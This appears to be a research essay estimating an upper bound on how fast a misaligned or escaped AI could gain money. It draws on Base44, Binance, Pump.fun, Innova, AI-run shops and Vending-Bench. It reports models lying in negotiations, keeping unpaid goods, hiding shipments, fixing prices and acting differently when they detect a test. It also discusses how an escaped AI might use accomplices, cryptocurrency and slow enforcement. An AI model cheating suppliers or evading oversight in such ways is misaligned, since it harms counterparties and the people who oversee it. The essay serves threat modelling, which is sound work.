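Base44 came closer to being a one-person company than Midjourney, which had 40 employees. Maor Shlomo started Base44 in early 2025 to turn written descriptions into apps, as Lovable does. About six months later, the website builder Wix bought it for $80 million in cash. Shlomo was the sole owner, but he had eight employees by then, and TechCrunch reported that the employees would share $25 million of the price.

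Base44 made a profit of $189,000 in the month before the sale, after paying for its AI models. Wix therefore paid about 35 times Base44's annualised profit. By comparison, an AI that grew at Cursor's pace and kept 85% of its revenue would have about $18 million after a year, so selling a young company can bring in more money, sooner, than running it.

An AI would find it hard to copy Base44's $80 million sale without a human accomplice. A buyer at that price will look closely at who owns the company, and it usually wants the founder to stay. Base44's founder, Shlomo, was also experienced, and his previous company had raised more than $100 million. So Base44 is good evidence that a growing software company needs very few staff, but weaker evidence that a newcomer with no identity could sell such a company.

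Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, had even fewer employees. In early 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI would make a one-person billion-dollar company possible. In April 2026 the New York Times presented Medvi as close to that, a $1.8 billion company with two employees, its founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. The $1.8 billion was a sales forecast for 2026. The newspaper reported sales of $401 million in 2025, Medvi's first full year, which would make its growth comparable to that of the record companies.

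AI tools wrote the website's code and text and answered customers' questions, according to Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber*. Gallagher mainly handled marketing and sales. But Medvi bought its medical services from established telehealth companies, so many more than two people did the work.

Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* warns that Medvi's story looks less promising when examined closely. The US Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter that February about claims on its website. Medvi also benefited from enormous existing demand for weight-loss drugs.

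An upper bound can include Medvi despite its questionable marketing, because a misaligned AI might market its products the same way. False sales figures would be a reason to exclude it, but most doubts have been about Medvi's conduct and the claim that two people did everything. Medvi's example suggests that a company can outsource even work that needs licensed professionals, as long as someone can sign the contracts.

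### An AI shopkeeper in an office

In all these companies, people still made the main decisions. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents on real tasks, has tried leaving those decisions to an AI. Its best-known experiment is Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

During the first phase in early 2025, the shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set the prices, answer customers and order supplies. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

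The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

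The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran the business with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less, since it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

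The sums were still tiny. The AI chief executive's revenue target for one quarter was $15,000. People also continued to approve purchases, deliver goods and get the agents out of trouble. The agents were once ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries, until an employee told them that US law specifically bans such contracts.

Hostile customers caused worse problems. Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the system went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had talked it into giving away all its stock. Most customers don't try this hard to cheat a shop, but a larger business with weak defences would probably attract people who do.

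Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that, less than a year later, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people could hardly run the office vending machine much better than AI could. The agents still struggled with many tasks at once. One that took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before it was due.

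### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs also runs simulations, which let it compare models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run, partly to test whether they could acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date.

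The current version gives each model $500 and one simulated year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last row is Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

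| Player | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 | 126 |

GPT-6 Astra doubled its money about every 2.4 months on average, as fast as some of the record-setting companies doubled their revenue. But fast growth is easier when starting from $500, and it is hard to sustain because one vending machine can sell only a limited amount. An agent that made $15,000 a year from each machine would need more than 6,000 machines to make $100 million a year.

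Astra's result is about a quarter of the human estimate. The gap is closing quickly. When Andon Labs released this version in November 2025, the best score was about $5,500. If scores kept tripling roughly every ten months, a model would match the human estimate around the end of 2027.

The scores may understate what some models can do, because models may behave differently when they detect a possible test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after it recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It identified suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints as possible traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

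Other models made money by cheating. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Some models also tried to fix prices when they ran competing vending machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

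Real suppliers would probably stop dealing with a business that did this, so the simulation may reward dishonesty too much. But the results suggest that the excessive generosity in Project Vend wasn't a lasting feature of AI-run businesses.

### A shop and a café with real customers

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave Luna, a Claude-based agent, $100,000 to run it. Luna hired the staff, and it chooses the stock, sets prices and plans shifts. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that at the opening Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

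After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000. The AI had cost about the same, or roughly $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a human manager's salary in San Francisco. But it sold very little, perhaps partly because its prices were high. For example, it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

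The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 missing from the account. Luna can have spent only about $60,000, which is the missing $40,000 plus $20,000 of sales. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. The remaining $22,500 could hardly have paid for stock and several months of wages, so Andon Labs presumably covers some of the costs. Entrepreneur reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. That figure may include more of these costs, or Entrepreneur may have mistaken the account balance for the loss.

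Luna depends on its staff for more than physical work. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, another employee said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

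The Stockholm café did no better. In the café's first months, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and repeatedly missed the bakery's deadline for ordering bread. Andon Labs then switched Mona to an OpenAI model, which controlled spending more carefully.

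That model apparently overcorrected. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food because some of it had gone to waste, so people who came in for lunch left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI's running costs equalled or exceeded the café's takings. Both businesses had received free worldwide publicity, which most new shops don't get.

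These failures are weaker evidence about an AI that set out to make money. Shops involve rent, stock and physical work, and Petersson says that AI performs better in simpler operations. A misaligned AI would more likely sell software, where it could do most of the work itself and wouldn't need a good location. It might also be less eager to please. Anthropic suspects that many of Project Vend's bad decisions came from training the models to be helpful.

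But some of the mistakes had little to do with running a shop. Mona cut waste without considering what customers wanted, and a software company could fail in the same way by cutting costs until its product was no longer worth buying. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a similar weakness in very different tasks. Its *Progress Report* (June 2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of opponents.

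This is roughly the opposite of what an AI would need to replace the last few employees at a company like Base44. Agents already write software well, but choosing the product, pricing it and responding to competitors depend on judgement. An AI with the mix of strengths and weaknesses that METR describes would probably grow far more slowly than the record companies. However, METR's report predates GPT-6 Astra, and results in simulated businesses have improved quickly. A cautious upper bound for the next few years shouldn't assume that having no staff would slow an AI's growth.

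## How fast have companies with a weak legal identity grown?

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had no bank account and no public address, yet it claimed a profit of $200 million in its second quarter of business. Based on its figures, it appears to have passed a $100 million run rate about three months after launch, while the fastest software companies took about eight months. So a company can grow at record speed without firm legal standing, at least when its customers pay in cryptocurrency. But people ran Binance and every similar company, and customers usually knew who those people were.

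Cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin, are digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. A shared public record called a blockchain lists the payments.

### Degrees of weak legal identity

A business can lack some parts of a legal identity and still have others.

| What the business lacks | What it may still have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A declared headquarters | Registered companies, staff and a well-known founder | Binance |
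| A licence where its customers live | A company registered somewhere else | BitMEX |
| Publicly named founders | A registered company that few customers know about | Pump.fun in its first months |
| Any company at all | Software and the people who use it | Bitcoin |

The businesses with no legal entity grew slowly. Researchers estimate that Bitcoin's unknown inventor collected about 1.1 million bitcoins in the currency's early days. These were not worth $100 million until 2013, four years after Bitcoin started, and almost none have ever been transferred. Silk Road, an illegal online market whose operator hid his name, earned about $13 million in commissions in two and a half years, according to US prosecutors. But few people owned cryptocurrency at the time, so both cases may understate how fast an anonymous business could grow today.

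### Binance's first year

Changpeng Zhao started Binance in Hong Kong in the summer of 2017. He raised $15 million by selling the public a digital token called BNB, which gave its owners a discount on trading fees. *Binance Burns $30 million, or 20% of Profit*, from Finance Magnates, reports that Binance created 200 million of these tokens, sold about half and kept 40% for its management team.

Binance opened in July. FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit, later penalized it for conduct that began on 14 July. According to ForkLog, Zhao has written that Binance had 120,000 users within a month and was starting to make a profit.

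Two months after the launch, China shut down its cryptocurrency exchanges. Zhao moved Binance's headquarters and servers to Tokyo, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s crackdown helped Binance become the world’s largest cryptocurrency exchange*. His Chinese rivals were busy coping with the new rules, which he said gave Binance time to grow. By his account, Binance became the world's largest exchange in late December, about 165 days after it opened. A later settlement with OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, says only that Binance was the largest by March 2018.

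The profit figures for this period come from Zhao, and no audit of them has been published. They can be compared with Binance's token "burns". Binance promised to destroy BNB worth 20% of its profit each quarter, so a burn of $30 million implies a quarterly profit of $150 million.

| Quarter | Profit Zhao claimed | Profit implied by the burn |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | $7.5 million | |
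| October–December 2017 | $200 million | About $200 million |
| January–March 2018 | $200 million | About $150 million |
| April–June 2018 | $150 million | |

The first two claims come from a post by Zhao quoted in Asia Times' *Is Binance really making more profit than Deutsche Bank* (2018), and the other two from his interview with South China Morning Post. He may have given the newspaper the previous quarter's profit by mistake, since $150 million for each quarter would make $300 million for the half-year. Bloomberg's *World's Largest Crypto Exchange Eyes $1 Billion Profit Amid Rout* (2018) also gives $300 million, but calls it revenue. If the lower figures are right, Binance made about $508 million in its first year.

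The $200 million probably overstates what Binance earned from customers in late 2017. Zhao explained in *Binance just burnt $40,000,000 in BNB* (2018), a letter that survives as a repost, that Binance counted the coins it held and converted them at the latest price. BNB had risen 220-fold in six months and bitcoin about sevenfold, so coins collected as fees in October were worth far more by the end of the year.

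In the letter, Zhao also put the average fee at about 0.03% after discounts, or 0.06% of turnover if the buyer and seller both paid it. To earn $200 million from fees in one quarter, Binance would have needed about $3.6 billion of trading a day. Bloomberg put its average daily trading at $1.5 billion in mid-2018, when Binance had twice as many users. Rising coin prices therefore probably account for much of the $200 million.

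This hardly changes when Binance reached a $100 million run rate, which requires revenue of $8.3 million a month. Binance's busiest day had more than $10 billion of trading, which would have brought in about $6 million, so two such days in a month would have been enough. Binance almost certainly reached that rate by the end of December, five and a half months after launch. If profit grew at a constant rate between the first two quarters, it doubled about every 19 days and passed an annual rate of $100 million three months after launch.

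### Staff, moves and the token fortune

Binance still had fewer than 200 staff in April 2018, Asia Times reported. According to Zhao's letter, 20 support agents faced more than 25,000 requests a day, which left each agent about 20 seconds per request. A backlog built up, but the exchange kept growing. Unpaid volunteers called Binance Angels helped look after its users.

Binance stayed in Japan only briefly. In March 2018 the country's regulator told it to stop operating without a licence, and Zhao gave up his plan for a base there. Financial Advisor's *Crypto's Billionaire Trading King Has Suddenly Run Into Problems* reports that Hong Kong's regulator had also warned Binance and several rivals. Zhao then worked with Singapore, Taiwan, Malta and other places that seemed friendlier. When asked about the company's headquarters, he said it was wherever the leadership team went.

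The BNB tokens that the management team kept were worth more than the first year's profit. Finance Magnates reported a price of about $12.50 in April 2018, which made the team's 80 million tokens worth about $1 billion. The team couldn't have sold them all at that price, since a large sale would have pushed it down. Even so, an upper bound based on revenue would not count this wealth.

### How much did the 2017 boom matter?

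Binance opened during one of the largest speculative booms on record. The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from about $18 billion at the start of 2017 to a peak of $829 billion on 7 January 2018, then fell by more than $600 billion over the next eight months. An exchange earns a share of every trade, so it earns more when prices rise and when more people trade.

Companies with firm legal standing also did well out of the boom. Coinbase, an American exchange with licences and bank accounts, reportedly had about $1 billion of revenue in 2017, although it had started five years earlier. No other new exchange is known to have matched Binance's first year, which suggests that the boom alone wasn't enough to produce such fast growth.

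Binance's growth stopped when the boom ended, but it stayed profitable. The Block's *Binance just crossed $1 billion in cumulative profit* (2019) estimated from the token burns that total profit had reached $1 billion by the end of September 2019. If about $508 million of that came in the first year, the next five quarters averaged just under $100 million each.

Binance grew even more strikingly in the next boom, and at a much larger size. In March 2023 the CFTC (2023), the US derivatives regulator, sued Zhao, three Binance companies and a former chief compliance officer. Derivatives are contracts that let traders bet on an asset's price without owning the asset. According to the complaint, which drew on Binance's own records, the company's monthly revenue from derivatives rose from $63 million in August 2020 to $1.14 billion in May 2021.

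Revenue from that one business therefore grew 18-fold in nine months, doubling about every 2.2 months, and reached a run rate of nearly $14 billion. Anthropic grew slightly faster in early 2026, but Binance had grown almost as fast five years earlier. Epoch AI's survey of precedents for OpenAI didn't include Binance, perhaps because it was a private foreign company and this growth lasted only part of a year.

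### BitMEX and FTX

BitMEX opened in November 2014 and sold bitcoin derivatives. Its main company was registered in the Seychelles, but its three founders, Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed, used their own names. Customers could place bets worth up to 100 times what they put in.

When the CFTC sued BitMEX in October 2020, it said the exchange had received more than $11 billion in bitcoin deposits and earned more than $1 billion in fees. The fees averaged about $170 million a year. The complaint didn't give the date when BitMEX first passed $100 million a year, but the exchange probably took longer than Binance, because the bitcoin market was small in BitMEX's first two years.

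FTX had firmer legal standing than the other two. It opened in May 2019 with well-known founders, took nearly $2 billion from investors and held licences in several countries. Accounts leaked to CNBC in 2022 show revenue of about $90 million in 2020 and $1.02 billion in 2021. FTX therefore probably passed a $100 million run rate in the second half of 2020, a little under a year and a half after it opened. Its revenue grew about 11-fold from 2020 to 2021, close to Anthropic's rate in 2025.

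FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it couldn't return about $8 billion of its customers' money. A jury convicted its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Customers' deposits had helped fund investments, political donations and property, so FTX's growth is weak evidence of how fast an honest exchange could grow. It may still be relevant to a misaligned AI, which might also be dishonest.

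Exchanges can also control far more money than they earn. BitMEX received about $11 in deposits for every dollar in fees, and the money missing from FTX was several times its lifetime revenue. Revenue therefore isn't a safe upper bound on what an AI could gather if customers trusted it to hold their assets.

### Hyperliquid and Pump.fun

Newer companies have needed fewer people. Hyperliquid, which opened in 2023, runs a derivatives exchange on its own blockchain. Traders connect a digital wallet instead of opening an account and can withdraw their money without asking anyone at the company. Its co-founder Jeff Yan, a former trader, gives interviews under his own name, but another co-founder uses a pseudonym.

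Hyperliquid took no venture capital and had about 11 staff in 2025. It collected more than $800 million in fees that year, including more than $100 million in August. The August fees equal an annual run rate of over $1.2 billion, or about $110 million per employee, compared with about $3.6 million per employee at Anthropic at the end of the year. Most of Hyperliquid's fees go towards buying its own token, so the company doesn't keep them as cash, but the purchases support the price of the tokens its team holds.

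Pump.fun lets anyone create a cryptocurrency in a few minutes, usually as a joke, and takes a fee when people trade it. Three young founders launched it in January 2024. They said little about themselves at first, and one used only his first name. Journalists and court papers later identified all three founders and a British company behind the site.

By late August 2024, about 217 days after launch, Pump.fun had collected $100 million. This is a harder milestone than the software companies' $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Lovable had probably collected about $14 million when it announced its record. At its reported pace, it would have needed about 14 months from launch to collect $100 million, about twice as long as Pump.fun took.

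Pump.fun collected more than $130 million in January 2025, a year after launch, at the height of a craze for joke coins. That is an annual rate of about $1.6 billion, compared with about $200 million for Lovable at the same age. Pump.fun's monthly revenue had fallen by about 80% by July, when it raised at least $500 million in 12 minutes by selling tokens to the public. The founders were no longer anonymous by then, but the sale suggests that a young company with weak legal standing can raise large sums very quickly without venture capital.

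The revenue figures for Hyperliquid and Pump.fun are more reliable than Binance's early claims because anyone can add up the fees on the blockchain. Some people may be trading against themselves to make a coin look popular, but they still pay the fees.

### Comparison with the software records

The times below run from launch, since most of these businesses charged customers from the start or soon after.

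| Company | Launched | Time to a $100 million run rate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | July 2017 | About 3 months, at most 5½ | The founder's claims, roughly checked against trading volume |
| Pump.fun | January 2024 | Less than 7 months | Public record of fees |
| Lovable | November 2024 | 8 months | The company's claim |
| FTX | May 2019 | Probably 14 to 19 months | Leaked accounts |
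| Cursor | April 2023 | About 20 months | Outside estimate |
| Hyperliquid | 2023 | Less than 30 months | Public record of fees |
| BitMEX | November 2014 | Unknown | |

Pump.fun's time must be under seven months because $100 million in 217 days is already an average of $168 million a year.

The crypto companies had no clear advantage as a group, since two beat the software record but at least one was much slower. They are also survivors in a field where hundreds of exchanges have opened since 2011 and many have closed after thefts or fraud, or for lack of customers. But an upper bound depends on the fastest case, so a cautious one should use Binance's three to five and a half months instead of Lovable's eight.

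### What took the place of legal standing?

Customers could judge several of these companies by their founders. Zhao had built trading systems for the Tokyo Stock Exchange and been chief technology officer of OKCoin, a large Chinese exchange. A former banker told the South China Morning Post that Binance's success wasn't luck, because Zhao had "a track record of working in the trading space". Hayes, Bankman-Fried and Yan had worked as professional traders. Pump.fun is the main exception, but customers needed to trust it less because they usually spent small sums and received their coins at once.

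Taking payment in cryptocurrency mattered more. At first Binance only let people trade one cryptocurrency for another, so it didn't need a bank or a card processor and avoided the identity checks that an ordinary online seller must pass before taking its first payment. Customers also can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment as they can a card payment, so an exchange can spend its fees immediately.

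Other companies still had to deal with the banks. Most customers first bought cryptocurrency with ordinary money, often from an exchange like Coinbase that had bank accounts and checked customers' identities. Many traders also held Tether, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for dollars and keeps reserves at banks and other institutions. In 2018 the investor Arianna Simpson called converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency a "clear bottleneck". A business that relies on other companies for this conversion can grow only among people who already own cryptocurrency or can easily get it.

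Binance also paid customers to recruit others. Someone who referred a friend received up to half of the friend's trading fees, a share Binance later cut to 20%. People could therefore profit from recommending the exchange without knowing much about the company that ran it.

### Did breaking the rules speed up growth?

Binance grew partly by ignoring laws that would have slowed it down. The company admitted putting growth and profits ahead of US law, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. For years, users could trade after giving only an email address. Zhao, then its CEO, knew that proper identity checks would put some customers off.

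Almost two years after Binance launched, Zhao told managers that the United States represented 20% to 30% of potential revenue, according to the Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*. The Record quotes a 2019 message in which he wrote that Binance would not have been as big if it had blocked American users from the first day.

He was probably right about the size, but excluding Americans might not have delayed the record much. Losing 30% of revenue sets a company back by about half a doubling, which is only ten days when revenue doubles every 19 days. The delay would have been longer if losing those customers had also slowed growth. That slowdown is quite likely because, according to the plea documents, large American traders helped other customers find someone to trade with.

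It is harder to say how much identity checks would have slowed Binance. The company began requiring them from all users in August 2021 and let the last unchecked users trade until May 2022. It remained the largest exchange afterwards, but by then it had a reputation and millions of customers. A newcomer that required identity checks in 2017 could have lost many of its first users to rivals that didn't.

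### How long enforcement took

Regulators took years to impose large penalties on these companies, though they noticed them much sooner. Japan's regulator warned Binance roughly eight months after the exchange opened, but Binance could leave Japan and keep serving customers elsewhere.

| Company | First major US case | Time from launch | Guilty plea, settlement or conviction | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
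| Binance | March 2023 | 5.7 years | November 2023 | 6.4 years |
| BitMEX | October 2020 | 5.9 years | August 2021 | 6.7 years |
| FTX | December 2022 | 3.6 years | November 2023 | 4.5 years |

FTX's case came sooner because the company had already collapsed. Prosecutors might otherwise have taken longer to discover the fraud.

Binance began to lose access to ordinary money before the US cases. In 2021 the British regulator warned about it, and several British banks blocked customers' payments to it. In June 2023 its American affiliate had to stop accepting dollar deposits after its banks cut back their services. These measures made it harder for new customers to join, but Binance could still serve people who already held cryptocurrency.

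Binance eventually agreed in its plea to pay $4.3 billion and accept an outside monitor for three years. FinCEN imposed its own five-year monitor and required Binance to leave the United States completely. Zhao resigned and served four months in prison.

Binance could afford the $4.3 billion penalty. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, alleged in June 2023 that the Binance platforms had earned at least $11.6 billion in revenue since 2017, and the penalty was about 37% of that. It was also about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion of profit that the Justice Department said Binance had made from American users, so breaking US law cost more than it brought in directly. But those users had also helped Binance become the world's largest exchange, and its other customers stayed. In June 2024, *Don’t look now, but Binance is back on top* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that the company had recovered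 from what had looked like ruin a year earlier.

BitMEX paid $100 million to settle its civil cases and later received a criminal fine of the same size. Together, these equaled about a fifth of its known fees. Its founders pleaded guilty in 2022 but avoided prison. In 2025 President Trump pardoned them and the company. The SEC dropped its own case against Binance that May, and Trump later pardoned Zhao. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence.

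Regulators may now be acting faster. Britain's financial regulator warned the public about Pump.fun less than 11 months after it launched, and the site then blocked British users. Customers in the United States sued its operators the following month, but by then Pump.fun had collected several hundred million dollars.

An AI that wanted money quickly could therefore spend most of it before a court imposed a fine, so a cautious upper bound shouldn't subtract later penalties. The penalties also depended on finding people and assets that the law could reach. Zhao lived outside the United States but travelled to Seattle to plead guilty, and his company stayed in business partly by cooperating. An AI acting alone would have no founder for prosecutors to charge, so they would have to go after its accounts, its computers and the people who dealt with it.

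## Are the records an upper bound for an AI?

The records don't set a hard limit on how fast an AI could gain money, because companies keep breaking them and sales are only one way to get money. They work better as a rough ceiling on what one new business could earn from lawful sales. Even that ceiling depends on who helps the AI and on how widely the forecaster has searched for fast companies.

### A record is only the best result so far

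If new companies are like past ones, the chance that at least one of k new companies beats the best of n past companies is k/(n + k). Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* derives the complementary probability, n/(n + k), that a new batch contains no record.

If a record was set among 10,000 past companies, one new business has about a 0.01% chance of beating it, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 new businesses beats it is 50%. The record is therefore a safe upper bound for a single new business, but not for 10,000 of them.

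The formula holds for any distribution of growth rates, but it requires the attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probabilities. *Records for the moving average of a time series* (2019) relies on the same assumption for the simplest case, in which the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n.

An AI may well not be exchangeable with human founders. To allow for this, suppose that one AI business is as likely to beat any given pace as the best of m ordinary startups. The formula then becomes mk/(n + mk). If m is below 1, the AI business is less likely than an ordinary startup to beat that pace. The table again assumes 10,000 past companies.

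| Value of m | Chance of a record with 1 business | With 100 businesses | With 10,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Much of the dispute about the argument is over m, the number of ordinary startups that would together have the same chance of setting a record as one AI business. Nobody has measured m. If it were 100, the AI would need to start only 100 businesses for an even chance of a record.

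Ten thousand AI businesses would probably count as far fewer than 10,000 separate attempts. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so many of them might launch similar products and compete with each other. Starting the businesses at $10,000 each would also cost $100 million, which is the sort of sum the AI is trying to earn.

On the other hand, an AI that owned many businesses would have the money from all of them, and none would need to break a record. Fifty businesses that matched the median business-facing startup in Moore and Andrusko's sample would together have more than $100 million in ARR after a year. (Those startups had founders, and they had impressed an investor, so an AI might need many more than fifty.)

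Record times have been falling, which makes the records an even weaker upper bound. Glick found that the simple model, which assumes no improvement, fits rainfall in Vancouver well but fails for athletics, where training and recruitment have improved. Under that model, records soon become rare. A random sequence of 100 attempts should contain about five, counting the first attempt, and one of 1,000 should contain between seven and eight. Many more than that would suggest a trend.

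Growth records probably resemble athletics records more than rainfall records. The mathematics magazine Plus points out that competitors learn from earlier attempts at the same feat, and founders do too. Each new startup can also use better AI models than the last. Epoch AI noticed a similar trend among much larger companies. Of the seven that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, six reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years. A startup founded next year may therefore have an m above 1 even if people run it.

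A record also covers only the companies that someone thought to look at. Innova Medical Group, a Californian company that sold rapid COVID-19 tests, grew faster than any of the software or crypto companies. Its president, Jason Xu, told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry in *Witness Statement of Jason Xu* (2025) that Innova was formed on 20 March 2020 and agreed that September to sell the British government 18 million tests. Good Law Project's *New company with just £85 in the bank made £20m profit* puts this first contract at £103 million, or about $130 million.

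Britain's health department, DHSC, then ordered another £152.5 million of tests for the period up to mid-January. If Innova delivered both orders on time, it sold about £255 million of tests in four months, an annual rate of about $1 billion. Binance took about three months, and Lovable eight, to reach a tenth of that rate. In a later contract notice, DHSC valued a single Innova contract at £727.6 million.

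Innova sold COVID tests to a government that was desperate for them. Scientists from the government and Oxford University evaluated 40 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Pasadena startup got billions selling COVID tests. Then came questions* (2021). Tim Peto, who led the initial study, said Innova's wasn't clearly the best: "It was the one that was available." Innova's founder, Charles Huang, had no track record in health, but the government could check the tests for itself. Although such emergencies are rare, an unknown seller may not need much of a reputation if the buyer badly needs the product and can test it.

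### Copies, cheap labour and constant work

An AI can work all 168 hours of the week, 3.4 times as many as a founder who works 50. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a set of scenarios about a future model, assumes that the model thinks five times as fast as people. With both advantages, one copy could do about 17 times as much work in a week as one founder.

Lovable took eight months to reach $100 million in annual revenue. If an AI did the work of a company like that 17 times as fast but couldn't hurry anyone outside it, the business would grow less than 17 times as fast, because it would spend part of its time waiting for other people.

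| Share of the eight months that depends on the company's own work | Time the AI would take |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6.1 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months |
| 75% | 2.4 months |

Nobody has measured this share. It is probably high while a company is building its product and lower once the product is on sale, because customers then have to hear about the product, try it and decide whether they trust the seller. If Cursor grew entirely by word of mouth, each customer took about two months to bring in another. An AI couldn't do much to make programmers talk to their colleagues sooner, but it could improve the product faster, which might persuade more of them to pay.

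Running many copies has a similar limit. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, expresses doubt that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of AI workers, or that so many would be useful outside a few suitable sectors.

The reply is a self-described non-specialist view, and an AI might coordinate copies of itself much better than a manager coordinates strangers. But the point about usefulness seems right for a single software company. Lovable had only about 45 employees when it reached $100 million, so most of a thousand extra workers would have had little to do.

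The copies also need computers. The AI that managed Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco cost roughly $4,000 a month to run, so 1,000 such agents would cost $48 million a year. An escaped AI running its own weights might pay much less, since its costs wouldn't include a developer's profit. If Anthropic's 85% gross margin is a fair guide, the computing would cost about $7 million a year. By comparison, a thousand employees at $250,000 a year each would cost $250 million.

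Cheap labour is a large advantage, but it probably does more to increase the money an AI keeps than to speed up its sales. An AI that started with almost nothing would have to begin with a few copies and add more as customers paid.

Other companies can also use AI labour, as Medvi and Cursor did, so the records already include some of its benefit. An escaped AI might also compete with businesses that rent the same model from its developer. Xu and Shulman argue that an escaped AI would end up with a substantial share of the world's resources only if its developer faced a very large "alignment tax", the extra cost of making its own copy of the AI do what the developer wants. But that argument is about the long run, and an AI could earn its first $100 million without outgrowing its developer.

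Together, an AI's advantages could plausibly cut the record time by half or more if its judgement were as good as a successful founder's. The AI agents that have run real shops haven't shown such judgement so far.

### Borrowed staff, money and reputation

The argument assumes that an AI would lack staff, a brand, investors and a legal identity. But the AI could get all of these from people, by working through an existing company or finding partners for a new one.

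Innova relied on other companies for nearly everything it needed. It belonged to Pasaca Capital, a private investment firm that Huang had founded. Xu says a Chinese manufacturer, Biotime, designed and made the tests. In Britain, a small firm called Disruptive Nanotechnology marketed them for Innova.

The small firm had £85 in the bank and £3,592 of debts, according to Good Law Project, a campaign group that took the government to court over pandemic spending. The firm's two owners contacted Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, in July 2020. It made a profit of £20.5 million in 2020/21, with no employees besides the two of them.

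That is about $27 million, 50% more than the $18 million an AI would have after a year if it grew at Cursor's pace and kept 85% of its revenue. The firm had almost no money and didn't make the product, but it was a registered company and had people who could get a message to the right official. An AI would struggle to get that access by itself, but it could offer a commission to someone who already had it.

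Partners can also take the money. Innova has been in litigation with its former chief executive and former chief legal officer. Xu says the company accuses them of conspiring to take money from it through a fraudulent commission scheme. Conn and Scott report in *'Power and greed' Legal fight over billions made by US firm* that former associates accuse Huang in turn of "squandering" or moving $1 billion of the profits. These are claims in a legal dispute, and either side may be wrong.

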